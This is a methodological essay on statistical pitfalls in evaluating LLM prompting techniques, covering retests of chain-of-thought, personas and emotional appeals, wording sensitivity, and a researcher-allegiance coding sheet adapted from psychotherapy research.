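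By the rule of three, 100 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence, and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 failure-free trials. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. These bounds hold only if the trials are independent, and 30 scenarios run 100 times each may provide much less information than 3,000 independent trials. The rule also doesn't establish whether one scaffold is safer than another. If one scaffold has no failures in 100 trials and another has three, the difference is weak evidence, because with equal failure rates all three failures would fall under the same scaffold about a quarter of the time.

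### Errors to look for

| Error | How it appears in a paper |
|---|---|
| Treating a non-significant result as equality | "No difference (*p* = 0.3)", with no margin or interval |
| Too few trials | No sample-size calculation, and a lead of a point or two on a few hundred questions |
| Ignoring the pairing | A separate error bar for each method and none for the difference, although both answered the same questions |
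| Counting repeated runs as new questions | Thousands of "trials" from a hundred questions, with very narrow intervals |
| Testing only the averages of runs | A sample size of three or five, equal to the number of runs |
| Choosing the margin afterwards | A margin just wider than the observed interval, with no reason given |
| Picking from many comparisons | One significant result in a large table, with no correction |
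| Comparing *p*-values | "A beat the control and B did not, so A is better than B", with no direct test of A against B |
| Treating no observed failures as no risk | "0% failures", with no upper bound |

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) illustrates the fifth error. It reports that conditions are equivalent within 5 points, based on three run averages per condition. Averages over the same questions can show how much a model's answers vary between runs, but not how the result would change with other questions. The experimenters kept the individual results but did not link them across conditions, so they could not run a paired test. Saving a question identifier with every result would have made the test possible, and publishing those results would let readers run it themselves.

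## Repeating the test on other models, wordings and tasks

A test with thousands of questions and a well-matched control can still cover only one model, one wording and one benchmark. People who read that "Let's think step by step" improves accuracy usually want to use it with a different model, in their own prompts and on their own work. Techniques that need only one model call are the easiest to retest, because the experimenter adds a sentence and runs the questions again. Researchers have done this for step-by-step instructions, personas, emotional appeals such as "This is very important to my career", and re-reading, in which the prompt contains the question twice.

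### The original claims and a retest

Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, using worked examples. The same year, Kojima and colleagues found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" could raise scores without examples. In June 2024, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff retested these and other claims for *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024). They used six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3, and 750 questions from five reasoning tests, all checked by hand for errors.

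| Prompt | Original claim | Average change in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy up 35.9% on average | 0 points |
| Expert persona | GPT-4's answers rated better 48.5% of the time | +1 point |
| Emotional appeal | "Relative performance improvement of 115%" | +1 point |
| Re-reading | Accuracy up by 2.5 to 2.7% on average | Significant gains on the two Llama 3 models only |

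The original evidence for emotional appeals was weak, because the paper tested eleven appeals and reported the gain from the best one. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the paper's results over all eleven, the relative improvement was 2.6%, close to what they found in their own tests.

The other null results are harder to interpret. The retest changed both the models and the questions, and sometimes the wording, so it can't show which change removed an effect. For expert personas, it also changed the outcome from the rated quality of an answer to its accuracy. Every prompt used the same questions, but the chi-squared tests ignored this pairing. At about 80% accuracy, such a test with 750 questions per prompt has 80% power only for differences of nearly 6 points or more, so it could easily miss a useful gain on a single model. Pooling the six models lowers that threshold to about 2.4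 points, but the pooled average would hide a technique that helped some models and hurt others.

Re-reading may be a technique of that kind. Its gains on the Llama 3 models remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 36 model-prompt pairings. But GPT-3.5, one of the models in the original study, did not improve significantly. To show that re-reading works better on Llama, Vaugrante and colleagues would have had to test the difference between the models' gains.

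### Reasoning in the baseline

Vaugrante and colleagues' plain prompt required a final answer after a marker but didn't restrict what the model wrote before it. GPT-4o averaged 531 characters per answer with this prompt and 931 with the step-by-step phrase, so its answers in the control condition probably already included a good deal of reasoning. That can't explain every null result, because GPT-3.5 often answered without reasoning and the phrase still didn't improve its performance significantly.

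Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*. They gave 29 open models the same questions in three conditions. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and another asked for only the final answer (the "requested" baseline). In the third, they wrote the opening of the model's answer and cut the model off after 16 tokens, which left no room for reasoning (the "forced" baseline).

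When asked for only an answer, many models wrote more. On GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 43% of the requested answers ran past 16 tokens, and about two thirds of these long answers contained a step of reasoning. Of the long requested answers on MATH-500, 38.0% were right. On the same questions, 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of chain-of-thought answers were right.

Ariel and colleagues also tested Qwen4-Max, a strong commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, chain-of-thought scored 2.7 points higher than the model's requested answers and 16.0 points higher than its forced ones. The model had written long answers to 79% of the requests. If long answers score like chain-of-thought and short ones like forced answers, chain-of-thought can improve only the remaining 21%, which predicts a gain of 16.0 × 0.21 ≈ 3.4 points over the requested answers.

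Someone deciding whether to add the phrase to a working prompt should expect a gain of about 2.7 points. The 16.0-point figure is a better estimate of what written reasoning contributes, though starting a model's reply and cutting it short can disturb the answer in other ways. Ariel and colleagues found that 16 of 20 published comparisons had left the model free to reason in the baseline. Switching baselines reversed which model gained more in about one in five pairs of models.

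### The same prompts on different models

To find out whether an effect depends on the model, experimenters need to run the same prompts on several models and compare the gains. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this on GSM8K with three models from 2024. One of them, Mathstral, specialises in mathematical reasoning, and the other two are general-purpose.

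| Model | Question alone | "Let's think step by step" | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 79.3 |

The phrase added 14.1 points for Llama and 2.3 each for Mathstral and Qwen, a difference of 11.8 points. Llama's greater room to improve doesn't fully explain this difference, because the phrase also removed a larger share of its errors (43%, compared with 14% for Mathstral and 20% for Qwen). Worked examples, the original form of chain-of-thought, helped Llama and hurt the other two. Mathstral's score recovered to 83.3% when the examples were its own solutions instead of the dataset's, so the unfamiliar style and format of the dataset's examples probably caused most of the loss.

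Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, made a much broader comparison of seven techniques with a direct request for the answer. They used ten multiple-choice datasets, with the same questions and scoring for every prompt. Eight of the models ran without built-in reasoning, and four others reasoned before answering regardless of the prompt. The table gives the average change from the direct request, in percentage points.

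| Technique | Models without built-in reasoning | Models with built-in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall similar problems first | +4.69 | −0.37 |
| Make a plan, then solve | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Think step by step | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Think step by step "as a reliability engineer" | +4.25 | −0.50 |
| Reason inductively, step by step | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Write a background document first | −1.09 | −2.95 |
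| Repeat the question | −1.15 | −0.39 |

The five techniques that ask for reasoning all helped the first group of models by nearly the same amount, as a common factor would predict. Planning, recalling similar problems and reasoning inductively each have their own theory, but asking the model to think step by step worked about as well as any of them. The direct prompt only asked models not to reason, so the 4-point gains may understate the effect of reasoning if some models reasoned anyway.

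None of the five techniques helped the second group. The *p*-values imply that the 90% interval for each of these five differences, and for repeating the question, lies within about 1.3 points of zero. By the equivalence test described earlier, the techniques were therefore equivalent to a direct request at a margin of 2 points, at least for these four models on these datasets. But the two groups contain different models, so something other than built-in reasoning could have contributed to the difference in results.

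A retest can also fail because of its scoring. The prompt that asks the model to recall similar problems makes it give several practice answers before the real one. Preet and colleagues scored the last answer in each response and got 52.96% for the first group, but scoring the first answer would have given 22.50%. In Pushkin and colleagues' tests, Qwen with one worked example scored 3.0% when a program looked for the dataset's answer marker, and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked for the final number.

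### Personas

The evidence on personas varies in ways that a single average would hide. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did significantly better on 37% of the tasks, and significantly worse on none, when given the persona of an expert in the question's field. Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of the tasks and better on 11% when given the personas of narrower specialists.

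Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models personas with irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, and found that these could lower accuracy by almost 30 points. That figure is for the worst persona in a set. The worst of a dozen names will usually fall a little below the baseline by chance, but chance can't plausibly explain a drop of that size. An irrelevant persona is a good matched control for an expert one, because both give the model a role but only the expert persona mentions expertise. Most earlier research could not have separated the effect of expertise from the effect of having a role. Of the 21 papers Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed, several had no condition without a persona, and 15 tested only OpenAI's models.

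Preet and colleagues' table contains a small additive study of a persona. Adding "as a reliability engineer" to the step-by-step instruction lowered accuracy by 0.16 points in the first group of models and 0.36 in the second. The role suits only one of the ten datasets, which concerns faults in industrial equipment, so this is a weak test of whether a well-chosen expert persona helps.

The effect of a persona also seems to depend on the task. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues' finding that personas do not reliably improve answers to factual questions. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes a study called PRISM, in which expert personas helped on tasks that depend on alignment but hurt on those that depend on recalling knowledge. Someone who uses a persona to set the tone of an answer may therefore get that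 tone but lose some accuracy.

### How much the wording matters

The rest of a prompt may matter more than the technique it contains. In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 to find three psychological constructs in people's writing: gratitude, positive meaning making (seeing some good in a bad experience) and negative core beliefs. For each construct they wrote several versions of the definition, the task and the coding rules, and combined them at random into 50 prompts. They picked the best and worst prompts on one set of texts and compared them on another.

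The measure was F1, which combines the share of true cases the model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The best and worst prompts differed by 0.06 to 0.28, although all 50 were reasonable descriptions of the same task. Once the experimenters had chosen a good prompt and good examples, adding a persona raised F1 by only 0.01 on average, and chain-of-thought lowered it slightly.

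The effect of chain-of-thought also depended on the rest of the prompt. The next table shows the results when Anglin and colleagues added written reasoning to the examples in prompts about negative core beliefs.

| Model | Wording | Examples only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Worst of 50 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | Best of 50 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 | Worst of 50 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
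| Llama 3.3 | Best of 50 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

An experimenter who tested one model with one wording could have obtained any of these four results. Only 65 of the texts in this comparison expressed a negative core belief, so the changes of 0.02 or 0.03 may be noise, but the fall from 0.81 to 0.45 is far too large to be noise. The worst of 50 wordings is an extreme case, and most people's first attempt would score nearer the middle.

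### Irrelevant text that raises scores

If wording matters this much, a search through many wordings should find some that raise the score whether or not they contain a good idea. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spurious Prompts*. They had a language model write 24 prompts unrelated to the task, many about rituals, sealed rooms or night watches. A filter rejected any that contained task vocabulary or advice on solving problems. They scored the prompts on training questions, had the model write 24 variations on the best five, and repeated this step twice more. They then chose the prompt that scored best on validation questions and scored it on a separate test set.

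The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks. PromptWizard is a program that tunes a relevant prompt to a benchmark.

| Model | Best of seven named techniques | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 |

Along with the noise, each of these prompts told the model to answer the question directly and ended with a rule about the format of the answer. Some of the gain on the largest model probably came from correcting a poor baseline. Its best score on GSM8K with a named technique was 83.1%, while the older and much smaller Qwen2.5-7B reached 90.9% in Pushkin and colleagues' tests. But the format rule doesn't explain every gain, because on a set of murder mysteries the smallest model scored close to chance with that rule alone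 and better with the full prompt.

The prompts transferred poorly between tasks and models. OLMo scored 89.7% on GSM8K with the prompt found for that benchmark but 14.2% with the one found for medical questions, perhaps partly because the medical prompt prescribed the wrong kind of answer. The smallest Qwen model scored 37.8% with OLMo's GSM8K prompt but 53.2% with a prompt found for it. Searching on all seven benchmarks together worked better, and for the largest model it produced one prompt that did as well on average as seven separate ones.

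This result suggests a stricter control for techniques that their developers tuned on a benchmark. Batorski and colleagues scored their prompts on new questions, so the gains were real for one model on one benchmark, not just luck with particular questions. But a technique could have the same kind of gain even if its theory were wrong. To check, an experimenter can run the same search over irrelevant text, with the same number of candidates (96 in this case). If the technique does no better than the best text from that search, its gain is evidence for tuning and not for its theory.

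### Designing the repetition

The uncertainty of an average effect has several sources, and adding questions reduces only one of them. Suppose the true effect of a technique varies between wordings with a standard deviation of *σ*_w, between models with *σ*_m and between tasks with *σ*_t. If an experimenter tests *W* wordings, *M* models and *T* tasks, and these sources of variation are independent, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

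√(*σ*_w²/*W* + *σ*_m²/*M* + *σ*_t²/*T* + *s*²)

where *s* is the error from using a limited number of questions. Take standard deviations of 3, 5 and 4 points and *s* = 0.5. With one wording, one model and one task, the standard error is about 7.1 points, and quadrupling the number of questions leaves it at 7.1. With ten wordings, eight models and five tasks it falls to 2.7.

Researchers should sample the wordings before anyone sees a score, and use as many for the baseline as for the technique. Ariel and colleagues drew 24 templates at random from a large bank and applied each to every model in every condition. This also showed them which results were sensitive to wording. Rewording the request for a final answer reversed 13% of the comparisons between models on GSM8K with the requested baseline, but only 1% with the forced baseline.

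Researchers should hold some models and tasks out of the experiment until every choice is final. Ariel and colleagues ran a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, only after finishing their other analyses. Their rule for predicting a model's gain from the share of long answers had worked well on MATH-500 but failed on HotpotQA, where many correct answers are long names, so length is a poor sign of reasoning. Without the held-out benchmark, they might have recommended the rule for every task.

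Researchers should report the effect for each model as well as the average, with an interval for the difference between models. They should also give the date and the exact model version, because a developer can change a model without changing its name. Some comparisons are already impossible to repeat. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. If the experiment includes a few open models, whose files anyone can keep, later researchers can rerun at least part of it.

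### Why an effect disappears

When a technique that once raised scores no longer does, the original effect may never have been real. Newer models may also have learned in training to do what the technique was meant to make them do, or the benchmark may have become so easy for them that no technique can improve the score. These explanations predict different results in further tests.

| Test | Effect was never real | Model has absorbed the technique | Benchmark is at its ceiling |
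|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, new questions of the original kind | No effect | Effect returns | Effect returns |
| New model, harder questions | No effect | No effect | Effect returns |
| New model, prevented from using the technique unprompted | No loss | Score falls | Little or no loss on the easy questions |

Absorption best explains the results for step-by-step prompting. The effect was real, since the phrase still helped Llama-3.1-8B a great deal and also helped the models in Preet and colleagues' first group. Their second group averaged only 70.8% with a direct request, which left plenty of room for improvement. When Ariel and colleagues prevented Qwen4-Max from reasoning, it scored 16 points lower than it did with chain of thought. These results show that newer models reason without being asked, but they don't show that training on reasoning is the cause. Researchers would have to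 compare versions of one model from before and after such training to test that.

The large effect claimed for emotional appeals was probably never real, since the original data show a small average gain and the retest found about the same. But the retest used models from 2024, and a gain of a point or two is still possible. Absorption is also hard to test here, because an experimenter can stop a model from writing out its reasoning but has no obvious way to stop it from treating a question as important.

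Re-reading doesn't fit any of the columns well. It helped GPT-3.5 in the original study but not in the retest, where it helped both Llama 3 models. In Preet and colleagues' study, repeating the question slightly lowered the average score of the first group of models, which includes a later Llama model. The next step would be to run the original wording and questions on GPT-3.5 and both Llama 3 models, and then change one of these at a time.

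## Correcting for researchers' allegiance

The first tests of a named technique usually come from the people who invented it, and many of the later ones come from people who doubt it. Psychotherapy researchers call this kind of stake allegiance. Leykin and DeRubeis (2009) defined it in *Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* as a belief that a treatment is superior and that its theory of how patients change is right. Allegiance can affect a trial even when researchers are honest. Maddox and Berle (2024) mention in *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* that a researcher may pick a weak rival treatment or give one group more skilled or more thoroughly trained therapists. A researcher may also leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

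### How therapy researchers code allegiance

Authors seldom state their allegiance, so reviewers usually infer it from the published paper. In this "reprint" method, raters read the introduction, methods and references but not the results, and score how strongly the authors seem to favour each therapy. *Disclosure of researcher allegiance in meta-analyses and randomised controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou, 2015) used a six-point scale.

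| Score | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|
| 5 | An author developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists |
| 4 | An author developed the therapy but did not train or supervise |
| 3 | An author advocates the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists |
| 2 | An author advocates the therapy only, or its therapists had better training or more experience |
| 1 | The paper explains this therapy more fully than the other |
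| 0 | No sign of a preference |

They found some sign of allegiance in 793 of 1,198 trials, or 66%. The trials' authors had disclosed it in only 25 of the 793. The 66% includes trials that scored 1 because the paper described one therapy at greater length, so it probably overstates how many authors had a large stake in the result.

A seven-item scale by Yulish and colleagues gives more weight to what the researchers did. Goldberg and Tucker applied it to trials of mindfulness-based therapies in *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders* (2020). A therapy gains one point if an author developed or advocates it, and one if the authors also supervised or extensively trained its therapists. It gains another if its therapists had more training or supervision than the rival's, and another if its patients had more hours of treatment. It loses one point if its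 supervisor was not a recognised expert, one if the researchers cut or reordered its manual in a harmful way, and one if they stopped its therapists from responding as any reasonable therapist would. The raters then subtract the rival's total from the therapy's.

Both scales rely on papers that researchers finished writing after they knew the results. An author whose trial favoured one therapy may describe that therapy more warmly than before, and a rater would then treat the warmth as a cause of the result when it was an effect.

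### How strong the association is

Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, added ratings by the researchers themselves and by colleagues who knew them well to the reprint method. Together, the three measures explained 69% of the variance in outcomes across 29 studies comparing treatments. That figure refers to differences in results between studies, not to how much patients improved.

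Later estimates are far lower. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) pooled 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and outcome, which means that allegiance explains about 7% of the variance (0.26 squared). The 1999 review fitted three measures to only 29 studies, so some of its 69% may be noise, and the colleagues who rated a researcher's allegiance may already have known how the trials turned out. Goldberg and Tucker point out that the 2013 correlation was larger in meta-analyses whose authors believed in allegiance bias.

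*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) comes closer than a correlation to showing how much to discount a trial's result. It covers 240 trials, taken from 30 Cochrane reviews, that compared a therapy with a control such as a waiting list, usual care or a placebo, not with a rival therapy. An odds ratio is the odds of a good outcome with the therapy divided by the odds without it. Within each review, the researchers divided the odds ratio from trials with an allegiant author by the odds ratio from the other trials. The resulting ratio averaged 1.31 (95% interval 1.03 to 1.66).

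For example, suppose that 30% of control patients recover, and that a therapy doubles the odds of recovery in trials without an allegiant author. About 46% of its patients then recover in those trials. If the odds ratio is 1.31 times as high in trials with an allegiant author, about 53% recover there.

For CBT the ratio was only 1.07 (0.85 to 1.34), which is not significantly different from 1. Across five reviews of other therapies it was 2.35 (1.10 to 4.99). Judging by the published intervals, the difference between these two ratios falls just short of significance, so it is too early to conclude that allegiance has no effect in CBT research. The ratio reached 2.39 (1.15 to 4.99) where an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. It was 0.99 where researchers had checked that therapists delivered the therapy as intended, and 1.54 where they had not.

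Two recent reviews found that researchers' allegiance had little or no effect, although neither rules one out. Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, re-examined 50 studies that compared a humanistic therapy, such as client-centred therapy, with another kind. Allegiance made a significant difference to two of five outcomes, but they concluded there was no clear evidence of an effect.

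Their estimates seem to show more of an allegiance effect than that conclusion suggests. At follow-up, patients in humanistic therapy had worse symptoms than the other patients by 0.37 standard deviations in studies with allegiance against humanistic therapy and by 0.16 in the rest, a significant difference. At the end of treatment the figures were 0.32 and 0.13, a difference that was nearly as large but not significant. On all five outcomes, the estimated deficit was smaller or absent in studies without allegiance against humanistic therapy. The outcomes come from overlapping studies, so they are not five separate confirmations, but they look more like a modest effect measured imprecisely than like no effect.

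Maddox and Berle found no association between allegiance and effect size in 17 trials of cognitive processing therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. Most of these trials showed little allegiance, so there was little to correlate with the results. Maddox and Berle's interval for the change in effect size per point on the seven-item scale ran from −0.05 to 0.19, which includes the 0.10 that Goldberg and Tucker found for mindfulness.

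### Bias, good judgement or skill

Even a strong association would not show that allegiance causes the results. Leykin and DeRubeis argued that the association is not proof of bias, since researchers may favour a therapy because it works better. If that is why they favour it, a statistical correction for allegiance would remove part of a real difference.

The allegiance effect may also reflect researchers' skill. *What is the investigator allegiance effect* (Thase, 1999) argued that allegiance is mostly a proxy for a team's expertise with its new therapy and for the low credibility of the comparison treatment. If so, the effect should be largest early in a therapy's history, when few others know how to deliver it. A benefit that depends on the inventors' skill is real, but other therapists may not be able to reproduce it.

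*Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (Munder, Gerger and colleagues, 2011) looked for signs of bias in 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Allegiance was more strongly associated with the results in badly designed trials, as it should be if it works by making comparisons unfair. This makes it less likely that the association reflects researchers' good judgement, because a preference based on real superiority should predict the results of careful trials too. Differences in how well conceived the two treatments were also accounted for part of the association. These findings don't count against Thase, who also expected weak comparison treatments to explain part of the effect.

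Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tried to hold real efficacy constant by using 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy that they considered equally effective. Allegiance still explained 12% of the variance in outcomes, which would not be expected if researchers merely favoured the treatments that work better.

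This is good evidence against the judgement explanation, though it is less decisive than it sounds. The outcomes varied little, so 12% of the variance is a small amount. Slight real differences between the versions could also produce some association. A team may deliver its own version with more skill, which the test can't distinguish from bias.

*Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?* (Zimmerman and Marcus, 2024) examined pairs of studies that compared the same two therapies for the same disorder but whose researchers had opposite preferences. The results were consistent with allegiance bias in 10 of the 19 pairs. In the dissertation behind the paper, *Allegiance Association or Bias?* (Zimmerman, 2021), they were consistent with it in five of the seven most closely matched pairs.

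Zimmerman and Marcus counted a pair as a sign of bias if one camp found its own therapy superior and the other camp either did the same or reported a tie. But a tie can occur without bias if one therapy is better and the other camp's trial is too small to show it. The true number of biased pairs may therefore be below ten.

Researchers' allegiance could bias a trial's results through the therapists' own preferences. Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2013), in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*, collected 39 trials in which the same therapists delivered more than one treatment. The researchers' allegiance strongly predicted the outcome in trials that did nothing about the therapists' preferences. It did not in trials that reported some control for them, but this second result rests on only six trials.

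Bias probably explains some of the association, but nobody has shown how much. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* distinguishes a potential confound from a proven cause. A potential confound is enough to make a result less certain, so if the winning method's inventors ran the whole trial, a reader can ask for better evidence without proving that they biased it.

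### Under-tuned baselines

In a typical prompting paper, one team invents the technique, writes its prompts, chooses the benchmarks and runs the rival methods. This is like a therapy trial in which one therapist delivers both treatments and invented one of them. Allegiance has fewer ways to affect the result in a prompting study, because the model can't pick up the experimenter's enthusiasm as a patient might, and a program often scores the answers. But allegiance may affect results even without a therapist. *Allegiance Effects in Assessment* (Lilienfeld and Jones, 2008) discusses findings that suggest a similar effect in studies of actuarial risk assessment, which uses formulas to predict, for example, whether an offender will commit another crime.

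In prompting research, allegiance is most likely to bias results through unequal effort. Suppose two methods are equally good, and scores vary across wordings of each method with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 20 wordings will score 3.7 points above the mean, and the best of five 2.3 points above it. If a team tries 20 wordings of its own technique and one of the baseline, its technique will therefore lead by 3.7 points on average. If the team tries five wordings of the baseline, the expected lead falls to 1.4 points.

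Retesting the chosen prompts on new questions removes only the part of this lead that came from luck. Suppose that real differences between wordings have a standard deviation of 1.6 points and chance errors one of 1.2, for a combined standard deviation of 2 (1.6² + 1.2² = 2²). Real differences then make up 64% of the variance, so on average 64% of the 3.7-point lead, or about 2.4 points, will remain on the retest. Those points come from better wording and are no evidence for the technique, because the baseline could have gained them too if its wording had been chosen the same way.

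Researchers in other computational fields noticed this problem long before prompting was common. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, from 2013, surveys papers that introduced new methods. These papers often reported that the new method was better than existing ones in some sense, but never that it was worse. The 2013 paper attributes this to researchers who search for a dataset on which their method wins, choose settings that favour it, or tune it to the data they developed it on. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* contrasts the decades of debate about how to design health studies with the lack of guidance on how to evaluate a new computational method.

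Audits in machine learning have found some large effects of tuning. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom showed that a well-tuned LSTM, a type of neural network from the 1990s, beat more recent language models. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 recent methods for recommending products or films. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple older methods often beat six of those.

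The problem persists. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert and colleagues retested methods of training models to reason about mathematics, using the same set-up for every method. Most of the reinforcement learning methods gave only modest gains, far below what earlier papers had claimed. For scaffolds, the choice of baseline matters too. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's 2026 re-analysis, many of the systems that beat a single answer did not beat a simple vote.

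Faulty comparisons can also work against a technique's inventors. Chain-of-thought looks weaker than it is when the baseline leaves the model free to reason, and sceptics can put too little effort into the method they doubt. In Batorski and colleagues' tests, the named techniques scored suspiciously low on GSM8K for such a large model. The first output limit that Bertalanič and Fortuna set cut many debate answers short.

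### A coding sheet for prompting papers

The sheet below adapts the seven-item therapy scale to prompts and scaffolds. A coder scores the technique and the baseline in each comparison, then subtracts the baseline's total from the technique's.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| 1. An author invented the method, sells it or has argued for it in print | +1 |
| 2. If item 1 applies, the same author wrote its prompts or ran it | +1 |
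| 3. The team tried more wordings or settings of it than of the other method | +1 |
| 4. The team chose the benchmarks or models while developing it | +1 |
| 5. It had more tokens, model calls or tools than the other method | +1 |
| 6. The team left out a part that its advocates consider essential | −1 |
| 7. The team ran it with settings its advocates would reject, such as a very short output limit | −1 |

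Suppose the inventors of a debate method publish a paper comparing it with a vote. They try twenty versions of debate on the benchmarks they report, allow it more tokens than the vote, and limit the vote's answers to four lines. Debate scores 5 and the vote −1, a difference of 6. In a sceptical paper, item 1 can apply to the baseline if an author has previously argued that the simple method is enough.

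Two people should code each paper separately, without reading its results. Goldberg and Tucker did this for therapy trials, and their scores agreed well even before they discussed them (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They scored an item zero if the paper didn't cover it, which makes a paper with few details about its methods look neutral. A coder can instead write "not reported" and check whether the conclusion changes when those items count as 1. Item 3 will probably be marked "not reported" most often.

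An analyst should also report item 1 separately, because it concerns a belief or a stake, while the other items concern what the team did. When Goldberg and Tucker analyzed it separately, having developed or advocated mindfulness predicted a 0.20 standard deviation larger advantage for mindfulness. When they added the other items, neither item 1 nor the rest was a significant predictor. Belief may affect the results through training and supervision, or 60 comparisons may be too few to separate the effect of belief from the effect of what the team did.

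### Estimating the effect at zero allegiance

Once coders have scored a set of studies, a meta-regression can estimate what the studies would have found without allegiance. It fits a line to the results:

gain = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × allegiance

Here *b*₁ is the extra gain for each point of allegiance, and *b*₀ is the expected gain when the allegiance score is zero. In Goldberg and Tucker's 60 comparisons, mindfulness beat other therapies by 0.13 standard deviations on average (95% interval 0.03 to 0.23). At zero allegiance, the estimated advantage was 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.15). Allegiance explained only about 5% of the variation between trials.

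The following invented example has eight studies that compare debate with a vote. The gains are in percentage points, and all eight studies are equally precise. (A real analysis would give more weight to the more precise ones.)

| Study | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegiance to debate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Gain from debate | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

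The average allegiance score is 2.5 and the average gain is also 2.5 points. To get the slope, multiply each study's distance from the average allegiance by its distance from the average gain, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared distances in allegiance:

*b*₁ = 24 / 30 = 0.8

*b*₀ = 2.5 − 0.8 × 2.5 = 0.5

The simple average gain from debate is 2.5 points (95% interval 1.0 to 4.0). The estimated gain at zero researcher allegiance is 0.5 points (−0.7 to 1.7), so these studies give no good evidence that debate helps, and a gain of 2 points is unlikely.

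If only the inventors had published, we would have just studies F, G and H. The formula would still give 3.0 points at zero allegiance, but the 95% interval would run from about −80 to +86. All three studies have allegiance scores of 4 or 5, so the line has to extend far beyond them to reach zero.

The method fails with only G and H, because both have an allegiance score of 5. Their average gain is 4.5 points. Debate might be worth 4.5 points with no effect of allegiance, or 0.5 points with 0.8 more for each point of allegiance. It might also do harm, at −1 point with 1.1 more for each point of allegiance. All three lines fit equally well, and no statistical method can show which is right. Dragioti and colleagues had the same problem and had to exclude nine of the 41 Cochrane reviews they considered, because every trial in them had an allegiant author.

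Even when allegiance scores vary across studies, a regression on them can mislead if allegiant studies also differ from the others in some other way. In prompting, the inventors publish first, and independent teams often retest the technique on newer models. If those models already do what the technique asks for, as seems to have happened with step-by-step prompting, the later gains will be smaller even if the first study was fair. An analyst could then mistake the effect of newer models for an effect of allegiance. Comparing allegiant and independent tests of the same model, where both exist, avoids this problem.

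### Preventing the problem

Running fair comparisons is better than correcting unfair ones afterwards. The easiest first step is for researchers to tune both methods equally and report how many wordings and settings they tried for each. Inventors will still have better ideas for improving their own technique than for improving a baseline. Automatic prompt search reduces this advantage if it tests as many candidates for the baseline as for the technique.

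Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, makes it harder for them to change benchmarks or drop an unwelcome result, such as Hu, Sandhu and Wasif's on breast X-rays. But it doesn't stop them from planning a weak baseline.

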